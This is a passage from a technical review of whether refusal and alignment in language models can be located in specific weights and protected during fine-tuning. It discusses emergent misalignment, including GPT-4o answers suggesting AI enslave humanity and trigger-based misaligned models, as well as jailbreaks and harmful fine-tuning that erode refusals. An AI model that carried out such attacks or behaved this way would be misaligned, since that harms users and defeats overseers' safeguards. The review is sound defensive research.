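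A shared core of weights could explain why removing the weights selected with one kind of harmful example also reduces another kind of harm, even when the two selections mostly differ. Suppose the malware examples and the hate-speech examples each select 100 weights, of which 40 are the same. The overlap is 40 shared weights out of 160 distinct ones, or 0.25. If those 40 weights contribute most of the effect, removing the malware selection will also stop most hate speech.

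Transfer can occur without any overlap between the selected weights. If a harmful answer depends on a chain of steps, removing the weights for any one step prevents the answer, and two sets of examples might select weights for different steps. Orgad and colleagues found something similar when they selected weights separately for giving harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and recognising it. No two selections had an overlap above 0.033, yet removing one sometimes damaged an ability associated with another.

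The selections that Li and colleagues compared still need a transfer test, which would remove the weights found from drug requests and check whether the model also stops refusing requests about cybercrime. If it did, the disagreement between selections would matter less than their overlap suggests. Li and colleagues call for research on how overlap relates to actual safety.

Even successful transfer of this kind would not show that freezing the weights shared by both kinds of refusal protects refusals of cybercrime requests. Those refusals may also depend on other weights, which later training could still change, as in the bottleneck example.

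### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is the clearest case of narrow data with wide influence. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) first reported the finding, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues analysed it further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in ways unrelated to coding. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

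*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that this failure differs from a loss of refusals because it goes beyond complying with harmful requests. Experiments on it measure whether responses are judged misaligned instead of whether the model refuses.

Orgad and colleagues asked whether this spread depends on particular weights. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, with 6,000 examples each. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the questions from the remaining 1,000. They used these answers to score the weights, with the same method they had used for harmful answers. They then removed the selected weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

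To measure how far the misalignment spread, they asked eight open-ended questions in two formats. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if GPT-4o rated it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and if it was unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. The last condition matters because a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally give bad answers to questions about money.

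Removing the weights reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and for all three subjects. In most cases, weights found from one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for example, one model with no weights removed suggested that a user fed up with her husband should steal from him. The version without the selected weights suggested couples therapy. Removing random weights of the same sizes didn't reduce emergent misalignment.

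The models still learned the narrow task. On a 0-to-10 scale of how strongly answers showed the bad behaviour in the training data, the original models scored at most 0.54. Fine-tuning raised the score to an equally high level whether or not the researchers had removed the selected weights. So the weights apparently affected how far the behaviour spread but had little effect on whether the model could learn it.

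This is partly encouraging for importance scores, since examples from a single subject identified weights that govern behaviour on other subjects. But targeting the weights that Orgad and colleagues had identified from harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. In these models, one set of examples mostly didn't cover both behaviours, even though both could reasonably be called "harmful". Weights chosen to protect refusal might therefore do little for a broader disposition to treat people well.

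The within-subject results may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose how many weights to remove to minimize the rate of emergent misalignment on the same subject, as long as factual accuracy did not fall too far. The tests across subjects are fairer in this respect. Removing the weights sometimes harmed other abilities, and Qwen2.5-14B lost a significant amount of coding ability when the weights for extreme sports were removed. The researchers also removed the weights instead of freezing them, so the experiment doesn't establish that freezing would have the same effect.

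### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad advice about one subject doesn't just learn to give bad advice on that subject. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the model becomes misaligned more generally. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026), measures of efficiency and stability showed that the broad solution is much easier to reach.

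A simple invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is a + 0.5d on medical questions and a on all others. The weight a affects every subject, while d multiplies a fairly weak signal that the question is medical. Both start at zero, and training rewards a tendency of 1 on medical questions. The model could learn this narrowly by raising only d, to 2, or broadly by raising only a, to 1, which is half as large a change. Gradient descent raises both, to a = 0.8 and d = 0.4. The tendency is then 1 on medical questions and 0.8 on everything else, even though no training example rewarded bad advice on other subjects.

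If the developer holds a at zero instead, training raises d to 2. The model learns the bad medical advice with no effect elsewhere, much as in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. Fisher scores from medical examples would also be higher for a than for d (1 versus 0.25), because the output is twice as sensitive to a. Scores from narrow examples can therefore identify a weight that matters everywhere, provided the model uses that weight on those examples.

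Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules to try to steer training towards a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better alignment on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. The test covered one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate is a fairly weak way to look for a different solution. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't easily avoid the broad solution by adjusting the learning-rate schedule.

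According to Orgad and colleagues, Fierro and Roger (2026) found that updates which cause emergent misalignment line up with shared directions in weight space. This is evidence of a common mechanism, but a direction can involve small changes to every weight, so it doesn't show that freezing a few weights would block the misalignment.

Other work finds common features in models' activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identifies three attention heads that recur across models fine-tuned on different data. On fixed responses, one model's activations at those heads could partly substitute for another's. Each attention head contains many weights, so this is coarser than localizing to individual weights.

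*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small group of directions in the activations. Removing them at every step of fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random group of the same size left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. But applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect. A plausible explanation is that the weights already carry signals into those directions, and training can strengthen the signals by changing earlier layers. If so, the shared mechanism may be easier to find in the activations than to protect in the weights.

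### How well established the broad effect is

Some of the apparent breadth may come from the data and the judge. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also consider the evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment limited, which conflicts with the claims about shared heads and directions.

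Bad content may not be the only cause either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. It is therefore important to compare each set of bad examples with a similar set of good ones, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does. That paper also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or cutoff used to score the same answers, and it describes the cause of the broad generalization as unsettled.

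These doubts apply to Orgad and colleagues' result, which depends on one judge, two cutoffs and eight questions. The result is unlikely to be purely an artefact, because it differed from the result with random weights, and a quirk of the judge should have affected both. It is less certain whether the weights they found would reduce misalignment on a wider range of questions.

### What an identification set for a value would have to cover

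An identification set for a value would need examples from different sources, since resampling one source can give a false impression of stability. It would also need to cover the different kinds of situations in which the value applies. For honesty, factual questions would not be enough if they never included situations where admitting a mistake would count against the model.

The reason for a behaviour can affect how it generalizes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, models trained to write insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class, which is a legitimate reason to write it. An identification set that recorded only what the model did, without varying the reasons, would miss this effect.

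The format of the examples can also matter. Orgad and colleagues got better results when they left out the markers that separate the turns of a chat. They suspect that including the markers causes the scores to pick out weights that process the format. A developer might not notice this error, because the selected weights would still affect refusals in any test that used the same format.

It is hard to judge in advance whether an identification set covers enough situations, because the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning vary from question to question. Zhang and colleagues found that average harmlessness scores after narrow fine-tuning could range from 73 to 99 (out of 100) depending on the question. The original model's activations on each question predicted only 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, but this might still help a developer decide which situations to add to the set.

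To check whether the scores generalize, a developer could leave out one kind of situation, compute the scores from the rest, and test whether protecting the selected weights preserves the behaviour in the situations left out. Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test, but removed weights instead of protecting them. The check can reveal poor coverage among the situations the developer has thought of, but it provides no evidence about others.

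A model's disposition can be entirely different in situations the narrow examples don't cover. *Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models were broadly misaligned when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so someone who didn't know the trigger would not have found the problem. Importance scores computed on examples without the trigger would also miss it.

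## What happens when the identified weights are protected during new learning

Researchers test protection directly by freezing the highest-scoring parameters while the model learns something new, then checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. Several groups have tried this since 2024. Some found almost no benefit, while others found that freezing prevented most of the loss of refusals.

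### Freezing weights, neurons and layers

Wei and colleagues found that refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat depends on less than 3% of its weights, then tested whether freezing the highest-scoring weights would preserve refusal during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. With nothing frozen, the rate of harmful answers rose to 53% after 10 examples and 94% after 100. Freezing about 10% of the weights left the rate at 52% and 94%. Freezing 67% lowered it to 23% after 10 examples, but only to 89% after 100.

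The frozen 10% probably included all the weights that the removal experiment found necessary for refusal. The most effective removals were from roughly the top 3% to 9% of weights by refusal score and spared those needed for ordinary tasks. If the freezing runs used the same scores, these weights kept their original values, yet the model stopped refusing. That would be evidence that a model can lose a behavior even when the weights necessary for it are frozen.

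Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways around the frozen weights. Their result fits this explanation, but it would look the same if refusal had always depended partly on weights they did not freeze.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, had much more success by freezing whole layers. They used their SafeLayer method to choose 9 consecutive middle layers of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, froze them, and trained the rest on 1,000 harmless examples, some about finance. The model then answered 2.9% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning and 10.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. It learned the new data about as well as the unprotected model, judging by how closely its answers matched the reference answers.

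Results for neurons fall in between. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, scored whole neurons and input channels by how much their activations varied on harmful and ordinary prompts. They froze the 1.3% that seemed to serve only safety, plus the top 6% of those that served both safety and ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca raised the rate of seriously harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1% with nothing frozen, and to 7.2% with these units frozen. Freezing all the units that served safety, about 72% of the total, limited the rate to 4.5%. This was still 15 times the rate before fine-tuning, though Li and Kim describe it as successfully preserving safety.

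Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze individual weights in a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B. They averaged the rate of harmful answers over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which rewrite a request to get past a model's refusals. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Parameters frozen | New training data | Harmful answers, nothing frozen | Harmful answers with freezing |
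|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10% or 67% of weights | 100 general instructions | 94% | 94% or 89% |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | 9 of 32 layers | 1,000 general and financial examples | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Li and Kim | 7.5% or 72% of neurons and channels | General instructions | 16.1% | 7.2% or 4.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 10% or 50% of weights | A downstream task | 53.8% | 34.0% or 18.4% |

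### Why the results differ

All four studies used a version of Llama-2-7B, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain much of the difference in their results. The number of frozen parameters is not the main factor either, since freezing 67% of the weights failed in one study and freezing 7.5% of the units helped in another.

The severity of the training probably matters. Li and Kim used the same family of harmful requests as Wei and colleagues and also counted refusal phrases, but they recorded only 5.3% harmful answers after unprotected training on Alpaca. Wei and colleagues recorded up to 94%, even though their model saw at most 100 examples. Some of that damage may not have been specific to refusal, because the measure also counts nonsense as harmful, and Wei and colleagues don't report general abilities alongside these rates.

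Severity can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Yao and colleagues also used a more damaging dataset of 4,000 harmless examples whose answers all began with "Sure, the answer is". Ordinary fine-tuning on it raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 58.9%, but the rate was 6.7% when the middle layers were frozen.

The most informative comparison holds the model and the data constant. Li, Yao and colleagues froze the middle layers of four models while training them on three datasets, which lowered the rate of harmful answers by between 7.7 and 84.4 percentage points. They repeated the experiments while freezing the same share of parameters as individual weights, chosen by Wei and colleagues' method. This never lowered the rate by more than 6.3 points, and sometimes raised it slightly.

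The position of the layers mattered too. In Llama-3-8B, freezing seven middle layers held the rate to 6.2% on the more damaging dataset, compared with 42.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing all 19 later layers lowered it only to 33.7%, and freezing the first six raised it to 65.8%. This is good evidence that the middle layers have a special role, although they also contain much that the model doesn't need for refusal.

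Freezing whole layers probably works better because it leaves training fewer ways to counteract the frozen weights. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 weighted inputs and a developer freezes 28 of the weights. Training can still adjust the other 72 to cancel what the frozen ones contribute. If the developer freezes the whole layer, its output for a given input can't change, so training has to change the layers before or after it.

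When the new data include harmful examples, changes to the unprotected weights can be enough to make a model answer harmful requests. Li, Yao and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 1,000 harmless examples mixed with some harmful ones, with and without freezing the middle layers. With 50 harmful examples, the model answered 7.9% of harmful requests when the layers were frozen and 26.0% when they were not. With 200, it answered 68.3% and 93.5%.

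The choice of importance score may also explain part of the disagreement. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues froze scattered individual weights in Llama-2-7B-chat while it learned maths, and the average rate of harmful answers fell from 20.8% to 9.2%. Their method ranks weights by the size of the gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes. Wei and colleagues mostly used SNIP, which estimates the effect of deleting a weight and can miss sensitive weights near zero. A developer could test this explanation with little compute by freezing equal numbers of weights chosen by each score and keeping everything else the same.

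Freezing a random set of the same size would also be a useful control, because any freezing limits what training can do. Li and Kim address this concern by comparing their method with LoRA and two other techniques that leave the original weights untouched. Safety deteriorated more under these techniques than under full fine-tuning, so they conclude that their method's benefit comes from finding the right units. But LoRA can cancel any frozen weight, so this comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if they froze a random 7.5% of the units.

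Slower learning is another possible explanation, since a model that has learned less of the new task will usually have lost less of its old behaviour. Li and Kim guarded against this by training their protected models for twice as many epochs, until the training loss was at least as low as without protection. However, their results on Llama-3-8B were weaker. After training on Dolly, another collection of instructions, the model answered 61.2% of harmful requests with no units protected and 51.4% with the smaller set frozen.

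Zhao and colleagues also reported that protecting safety neurons helps, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they tested two of Zhao's methods, SN-Tune and RSN-Tune. After ordinary fine-tuning on maths, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 9.3% of the time on average, compared with 54.4% and 55.3% with the two methods. The result for the first six layers of Llama-3 suggests that freezing the wrong parts can do harm, but such a large reversal may also reflect differences between the original methods and the versions Kim and colleagues tested.

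### Freezing combinations of weights

Kim and colleagues argue that individual weights are the wrong thing to freeze, because the information that supports refusal is spread across many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates. They run harmful requests and refusals through the model, collect the inputs to a layer and find the main directions in which these inputs lie. If the columns of U are those directions, the new matrix is

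W̃ = WU

They then score the entries of W̃ by the size of their gradients on refusals, freeze the top 10% and train the others.

The two-weight model from the theory shows why this can help. In ordinary coordinates, keeping the output w₁ + w₂ for the input (1, 1) means freezing both weights. The new coordinates are

a = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and b = (w₁ − w₂)/√2

The output for (1, 1) is √2·a, so freezing a keeps that output fixed and leaves b free to change. To raise the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 1, training lowers b by about 7.07. This changes the original weights by −5 and +5, which is the solution that diagonal scores missed in the original coordinates.

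In the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, freezing 10% of the entries in the new coordinates gave 14.7% harmful answers, compared with 34.0% when freezing in the original coordinates. The advantage was much smaller in Llama-2-7B-chat, at 6.9% compared with 9.2%, and freezing in the original coordinates left that model slightly better at maths (40.4% against 39.0%). Most of its improvement over unprotected training came from freezing itself rather than from the new coordinates. The claim that methods using the original weights are "fundamentally constrained" therefore seems too strong.

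Kim and colleagues also needed to freeze surprisingly little. Freezing 1% of the entries in the new coordinates gave 6.8% harmful answers, and freezing 20% gave 5.6%. The new coordinates may concentrate refusal in very few entries. But some of the protection may come from the change of coordinates itself, because common optimisers such as Adam scale the update for each coordinate separately and so may learn a different solution. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would settle this. The researchers also chose a separate learning rate for each method to balance safety and task performance, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

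### Penalties instead of freezing

EWC penalizes changes to important weights but doesn't block them, which should leave more room for new learning. Alssum and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then compared EWC with other continual-learning methods on the model. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered after each kind of new training, with the model's score on the new task in brackets.

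| Method | Maths | Film-review sentiment | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8) | 2.2% (90.4) | 9.3% (14.6) |
| Distillation of hidden states | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| Replay plus stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |
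| Replay plus unlearning (Refresh) | 0.2% (22.0) | 0.2% (87.3) | 0.0% (20.1) |

EWC prevented only about a third of the damage from the maths training. It did much better with coding, but the coding score fell by more than half. MagMax, the other method that works on individual parameters, combines the changes from safety training and the new task by keeping the larger change to each parameter. It did better than EWC on maths and coding, but worse than the methods that use stored refusals.

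These figures are weak evidence about EWC's potential because they depend heavily on the penalty strength λ, and Alssum and colleagues report neither its value nor how they chose it. The penalty looks too weak for maths, where the model learned almost as much as without protection, and too strong for coding. A single setting is even harder to judge because Van de Ven found that the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between ways of computing the Fisher information. A fair comparison would vary λ and plot harmful answers against task performance for each dataset.

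Alssum and colleagues train with LoRA, but they also don't say whether they computed the Fisher information for the original weights or for the added matrices. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so a penalty on them alone would do nothing. A penalty on newly added matrices can also fail, because one of them starts at zero.

Suppose the output depends on w = w₀ + ba, where b starts at 0 and a starts at 1, and the Fisher value for w is 1. The Fisher value is then a² = 1 for b but b² = 0 for a, so EWC doesn't penalize changes to a. With λ = 1, applying EWC directly to w would give a penalty of 0.5 for raising w by 1. Training could make the same change with b = 1 and a = 1, for a penalty of 0.5, or with b = 0.1 and a = 10, for a penalty of 0.005. The penalty therefore protects w much less than it appears to. The problem is smaller if the developer continues training the same matrices that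 learned the refusals, because b is then no longer zero and EWC also penalizes changes to a.

Other methods constrain the direction of the update. Kim and colleagues compared several of them on Llama-2-7B-chat. AsFT, which penalises updates based on their relation to a direction associated with safety, cut harmful answers from 20.8% to 5.3%, but maths accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 41.2% without protection. SafeDelta, which selects among the weight changes after fine-tuning, produced 5.6% harmful answers and 19.8% accuracy. These methods may have preserved refusal largely by preventing the model from learning the new task.

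Some newer methods combine several kinds of protection, which makes it harder to tell which kind is responsible for their success. Kim and colleagues describe SafeAnchor as combining constraints based on the Fisher information with corrective replay. Replay alone works so well in Alssum and colleagues' tests that a good result for such a combination wouldn't establish that the Fisher scores had contributed much. Testing the method with one component removed at a time would show whether they had.

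### Protecting outputs instead of weights

The most effective methods in Alssum and colleagues' comparison work without locating refusal in the model's weights. One of them, DER, stores a small number of harmful requests, the model's refusals and the raw scores behind them, then penalises changes to those scores during new training. For the maths and sentiment tasks, 250 stored examples were enough.

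Distillation is a fairer comparison with EWC, since neither method uses stored requests during the new training. Distillation penalises changes to the model's final hidden states, the activations just before it chooses a token, on the user's own data. In the maths run, that data contained no harmful requests, yet harmful answers rose only to 2.7%. The same parameters process harmful requests and maths questions, so limiting changes to how the model represents maths questions apparently also limited the side effects on refusal.

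Distillation also has the least reliable results. Alssum and colleagues report 2.7% harmful answers when 10% of the maths examples are harmful, but 55.6% when 20% are. For both maths and sentiment, the scores for clean data and 10% harmful data are identical to the decimal place, which would be a strange coincidence. The method may work up to some threshold between 10% and 20%, or one set of figures may be a copying error.

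A-GEM is the closest thing in this comparison to a test of Springer and colleagues' theory that training drifts into sensitive directions. At each step, it computes the gradient g of the new task's loss and the gradient s of the loss on stored refusals. If their dot product is negative, the new step would damage the refusals, so the method replaces g with

g − (g·s / |s|²) s

For example, if g = (2, −1) and s = (0, 1), the adjusted gradient is (2, 0), and the second parameter no longer changes. A-GEM recomputes s during training, so it can track a sensitive direction that shifts.

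In the maths run, A-GEM kept harmful answers to 0.9%, compared with 66.0% without protection, with little loss of accuracy. Removing a single well-chosen direction at each step worked far better than EWC's separate penalty on each parameter, at least at the one penalty strength tested. When 10% of the maths data were harmful, A-GEM's rate rose to 16.6%, still well below the 76.7% without protection. In that case, the gradient from the new data conflicts directly with the gradient from the stored refusals, and the average over a few refusals may miss some of what needs protecting.

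Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that protecting weights or activations alone is insufficient. To a first approximation, the change in what a layer computes before its non-linear step is

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

where h₀ is its original input, Δh is the change in that input, W₀ is the original weight matrix and ΔW is the change in the matrix. The first term is the route through earlier layers, which lets training get past a frozen middle layer. The argument is less convincing as an objection to protecting weights throughout the model, because the activations for a fixed prompt can't change unless some weights do.

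CWAC, a method from Peng and colleagues, applies an approximate null-space constraint for harmful prompts and penalizes changes to internal features associated with refusal. They report that it consistently gave lower harmfulness scores than the other methods they tested, across four models. The penalty requires harmful prompts in every new training batch, so CWAC protects the model's responses to stored examples as well as its weights.

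Methods that protect outputs also have drawbacks. In the maths runs with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for distillation and 1.3% with no protection. The 1.3% isn't a sensible target, because the unprotected model had come to answer almost any request, but the gap between DER and distillation suggests that replaying refusals can make a model refuse too many harmless requests.

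Replaying stored examples also protects best against requests that resemble them. Kim and colleagues tested a replay method called SafeInstr on Llama-2-7B-chat. The model answered none of the plain harmful requests but complied with 35.0% of those that a jailbreak had rewritten to be persuasive, compared with 18.0% under WSR-Tune. Without the figure for the model before fine-tuning, it isn't clear how much of this compliance was caused by fine-tuning and how much was already there.

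Using a broader proxy for values, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that penalising changes in a model's outputs reduced emergent misalignment but hindered some benign learning. This side effect seems hard to avoid, because the penalty applies whether a new answer differs from the old one because it is harmful or because the user wanted the model to learn something different.

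### What relearning and editing reveal

If a behaviour can return through different parameters after researchers remove it, the network has spare capacity for rerouting. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers from models and then fine-tuned them, and the models largely regained the ability to give such answers. This is evidence that the behaviour returned through other parameters only if the removed weights stayed at zero during fine-tuning. Otherwise, fine-tuning may have restored those weights.

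In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted the neurons associated with a concept, retrained the model and tracked where the concept reappeared. It returned in other neurons, including some that already responded to related concepts. This is direct evidence that the location of a concept can change, but the retraining favoured that result by rewarding the model for recovering the concept. Training on maths or code doesn't directly reward a model for undoing its refusals.

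Parameters that a model doesn't currently need can also support new behaviour. Li and Kim found the 20% of units in the pretrained Llama-7B whose removal should matter least, froze the rest, and trained those units to follow instructions. The model scored 3.5 on the first turn of a conversation benchmark, compared with 2.8 when they trained all the parameters. Its general knowledge improved less (33.7% against 37.8%). Training one-fifth of the network was therefore enough to change broadly how the model responds, although instruction-following isn't a value. A developer who protects every unit that matters for refusal may still leave plenty of capacity for training to change the model's behaviour.

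Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where a fact appears to be stored does not predict which layer researchers can edit most successfully to change it. The best place to change a behaviour can thus differ from the place that normally produces it. Locating refusal in a model may therefore do little to help a developer predict where later training will alter it.

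During safety training, a developer could also use spare capacity to build backup refusal mechanisms, by disabling the weights that refusal depends on and training the model to refuse without them. Additional training can make refusal harder to delete, as in *Fail-Closed Alignment*, but backup mechanisms might be less resistant to fine-tuning. If they all feed the same later layers, a change to those layers could override them together.

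### Telling rerouting from poor identification

If freezing the identified weights fails to preserve refusal, the change must have come through the unfrozen parameters. Some of those parameters may have supported refusal before the new training, in which case the importance scores were incomplete and better scores might fix the problem. Or the scores may have been correct, and training changed the other parameters in a way that bypassed the original mechanism.

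Suppose a model refuses when an internal total is above 1.5. Freezing fails in exactly the same way in the two models in the table.

| | Frozen weights contribute | Free weights contribute, before → after | Total, before → after | Original total without the free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor identification | 1 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 1 | 1 |
| Rerouting | 3 | 0 → −2 | 3 → 1 | 3 |

Both models start with a total of 3, end with 1 and stop refusing. Restoring the free weights to their old values would bring refusal back in both. Removing the free weights from the original model distinguishes the two cases, because it destroys refusal in the first and has no effect in the second (last column).

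To apply the same logic in a real experiment, researchers could freeze the highest-scoring weights, fine-tune on harmless data until refusal falls, and then reset groups of unfrozen weights to their original values until they find a small group that restores refusal. They would then remove that group from the original model. A large drop in refusal would indicate that the importance measure had missed weights refusal depended on, while little or no change would indicate rerouting. They should measure the probability of refusing as well as the refusal rate, because a weight can contribute to a refusal that would have happened without it.

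The experiment also needs a run with nothing frozen, stopped at the same performance on the new task. If the weights left free in the frozen run change in the same way in this one, freezing didn't divert the learning, and those weights would have undone refusal anyway. A run that freezes a random set of weights, matched for size and position, would show how much protection comes from restricting training in general.

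Even a clear case of rerouting might be preventable. The free weights in the second row of the table contribute nothing at first, so a deletion score would miss them. Researchers should therefore check whether a sensitivity score would have flagged them in the original model. If so, using that score could have prevented the failure. If the weights became influential only during training, no score from the original model could have found them, and the developer would need to recompute the scores as training proceeds.

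Li and Kim come closest to identifying which changes caused the model to answer harmful requests, because they classify the units again after fine-tuning. In an unprotected Llama-2 trained on Dolly, more than half of the units that had served only safety now also served ordinary tasks. When weights were frozen, fewer safety units were converted to ordinary tasks. Their comparison shows how the units' roles shift, but not which changes caused the harmful answers.

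Repeating the test would show whether protecting a limited set of weights can be enough. After each failure, researchers could also freeze the newly found group and train again from the original model. If refusal held after two or three rounds while the model still learned its new task, protecting weights would be practical for that kind of training. If every round revealed another group that had played no part before, the developer would run out of weights to train before blocking every way that training can undo refusal.

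## What training leaves behind in the weights

Many developers publish a model both before and after safety training. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly what the training changed, without an importance score. If part of that change affected only safety, a developer could protect that part during later fine-tuning. Studies of this kind mostly compare finished models and rarely intervene on them, so they show where training changed the weights better than they show what the changed weights do.

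### Subtracting one model from another

Training may change most of the millions of entries in a weight matrix, so researchers look for the main directions of the change using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by how much of the change each one contains. If safety training adds 2 to the top-left entry of a two-by-two matrix and 0.5 to the bottom-right entry, the strongest direction corresponds to the change in the top-left entry. It contains 4 of the 4.25 total squared change, or 94%.

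Suppose that fine-tuning on a new task adds 0.3 to each entry in the top row and 0.4 to each entry in the bottom row. The top row contains 36% of this update's squared size (0.18 of 0.50). A developer who believed the strongest direction belonged to safety could remove that 36% and keep the rest. In real matrices each direction mixes many rows, but the calculation is the same.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this belief, which they say defences such as SafeLoRA and SaLoRA depend on. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found the main directions of the difference between the pretrained model and its aligned version. They fine-tuned the aligned versions on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest of these directions. As a control,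 they kept the part that lay in the same number of directions chosen at random from the same difference.

The strongest directions contained no more of either update than the random ones, but they had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows maths accuracy after the maths training and harmfulness after the harmful training. Another model rated harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Strongest half kept | Random half kept | Harmfulness, before → after | Strongest half kept | Random half kept |
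|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

In every model, the strongest directions amplified both useful and harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect.

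The claim that the two effects are equal is too strong for some of the models. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half accounted for 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half. For maths, the figures were 60% and 50%, a gap of one percentage point in accuracy that could easily be noise. The alignment directions in that model may therefore have had some special connection to harmful answers. Any such connection was spread across many directions, because keeping only the strongest 1% (about 40 of 4,096) raised harmfulness from 1.74 to just 1.81.

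The second experiment was closer to what a defender would do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on maths data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the update that lay in the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster.

They checked that the projections had not broken the models. After projection, two Qwen models had nearly the same MMLU scores as before and refused at most about 6% of harmless requests. The separation was no cleaner when they projected single layers or when they used a small Llama model whose only safety training was preference optimisation.

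They also repeated the experiments with directions from training on safe answers alone, which should separate safety from general helpfulness. But the training didn't make the models very safe, which weakens the test. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74.

### What overlapping directions can hide

A safety subspace might exist outside the strongest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the alignment, harmful and maths updates. Their overlap measure is 0 when two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when the space spanned by one set contains the other. If alignment and harmful training pushed the same safety mechanism in opposite ways, their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the maths update.

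They did not in any layer of any model. The harmful and maths updates usually overlapped most. This may be partly because both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the developers had produced the alignment update separately. But in the models trained only on safe answers, the maths update overlapped more with the safety update than with the harmful one, and a shared starting point doesn't explain that.

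In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They ran 5,000 maths questions and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model. The activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths questions.

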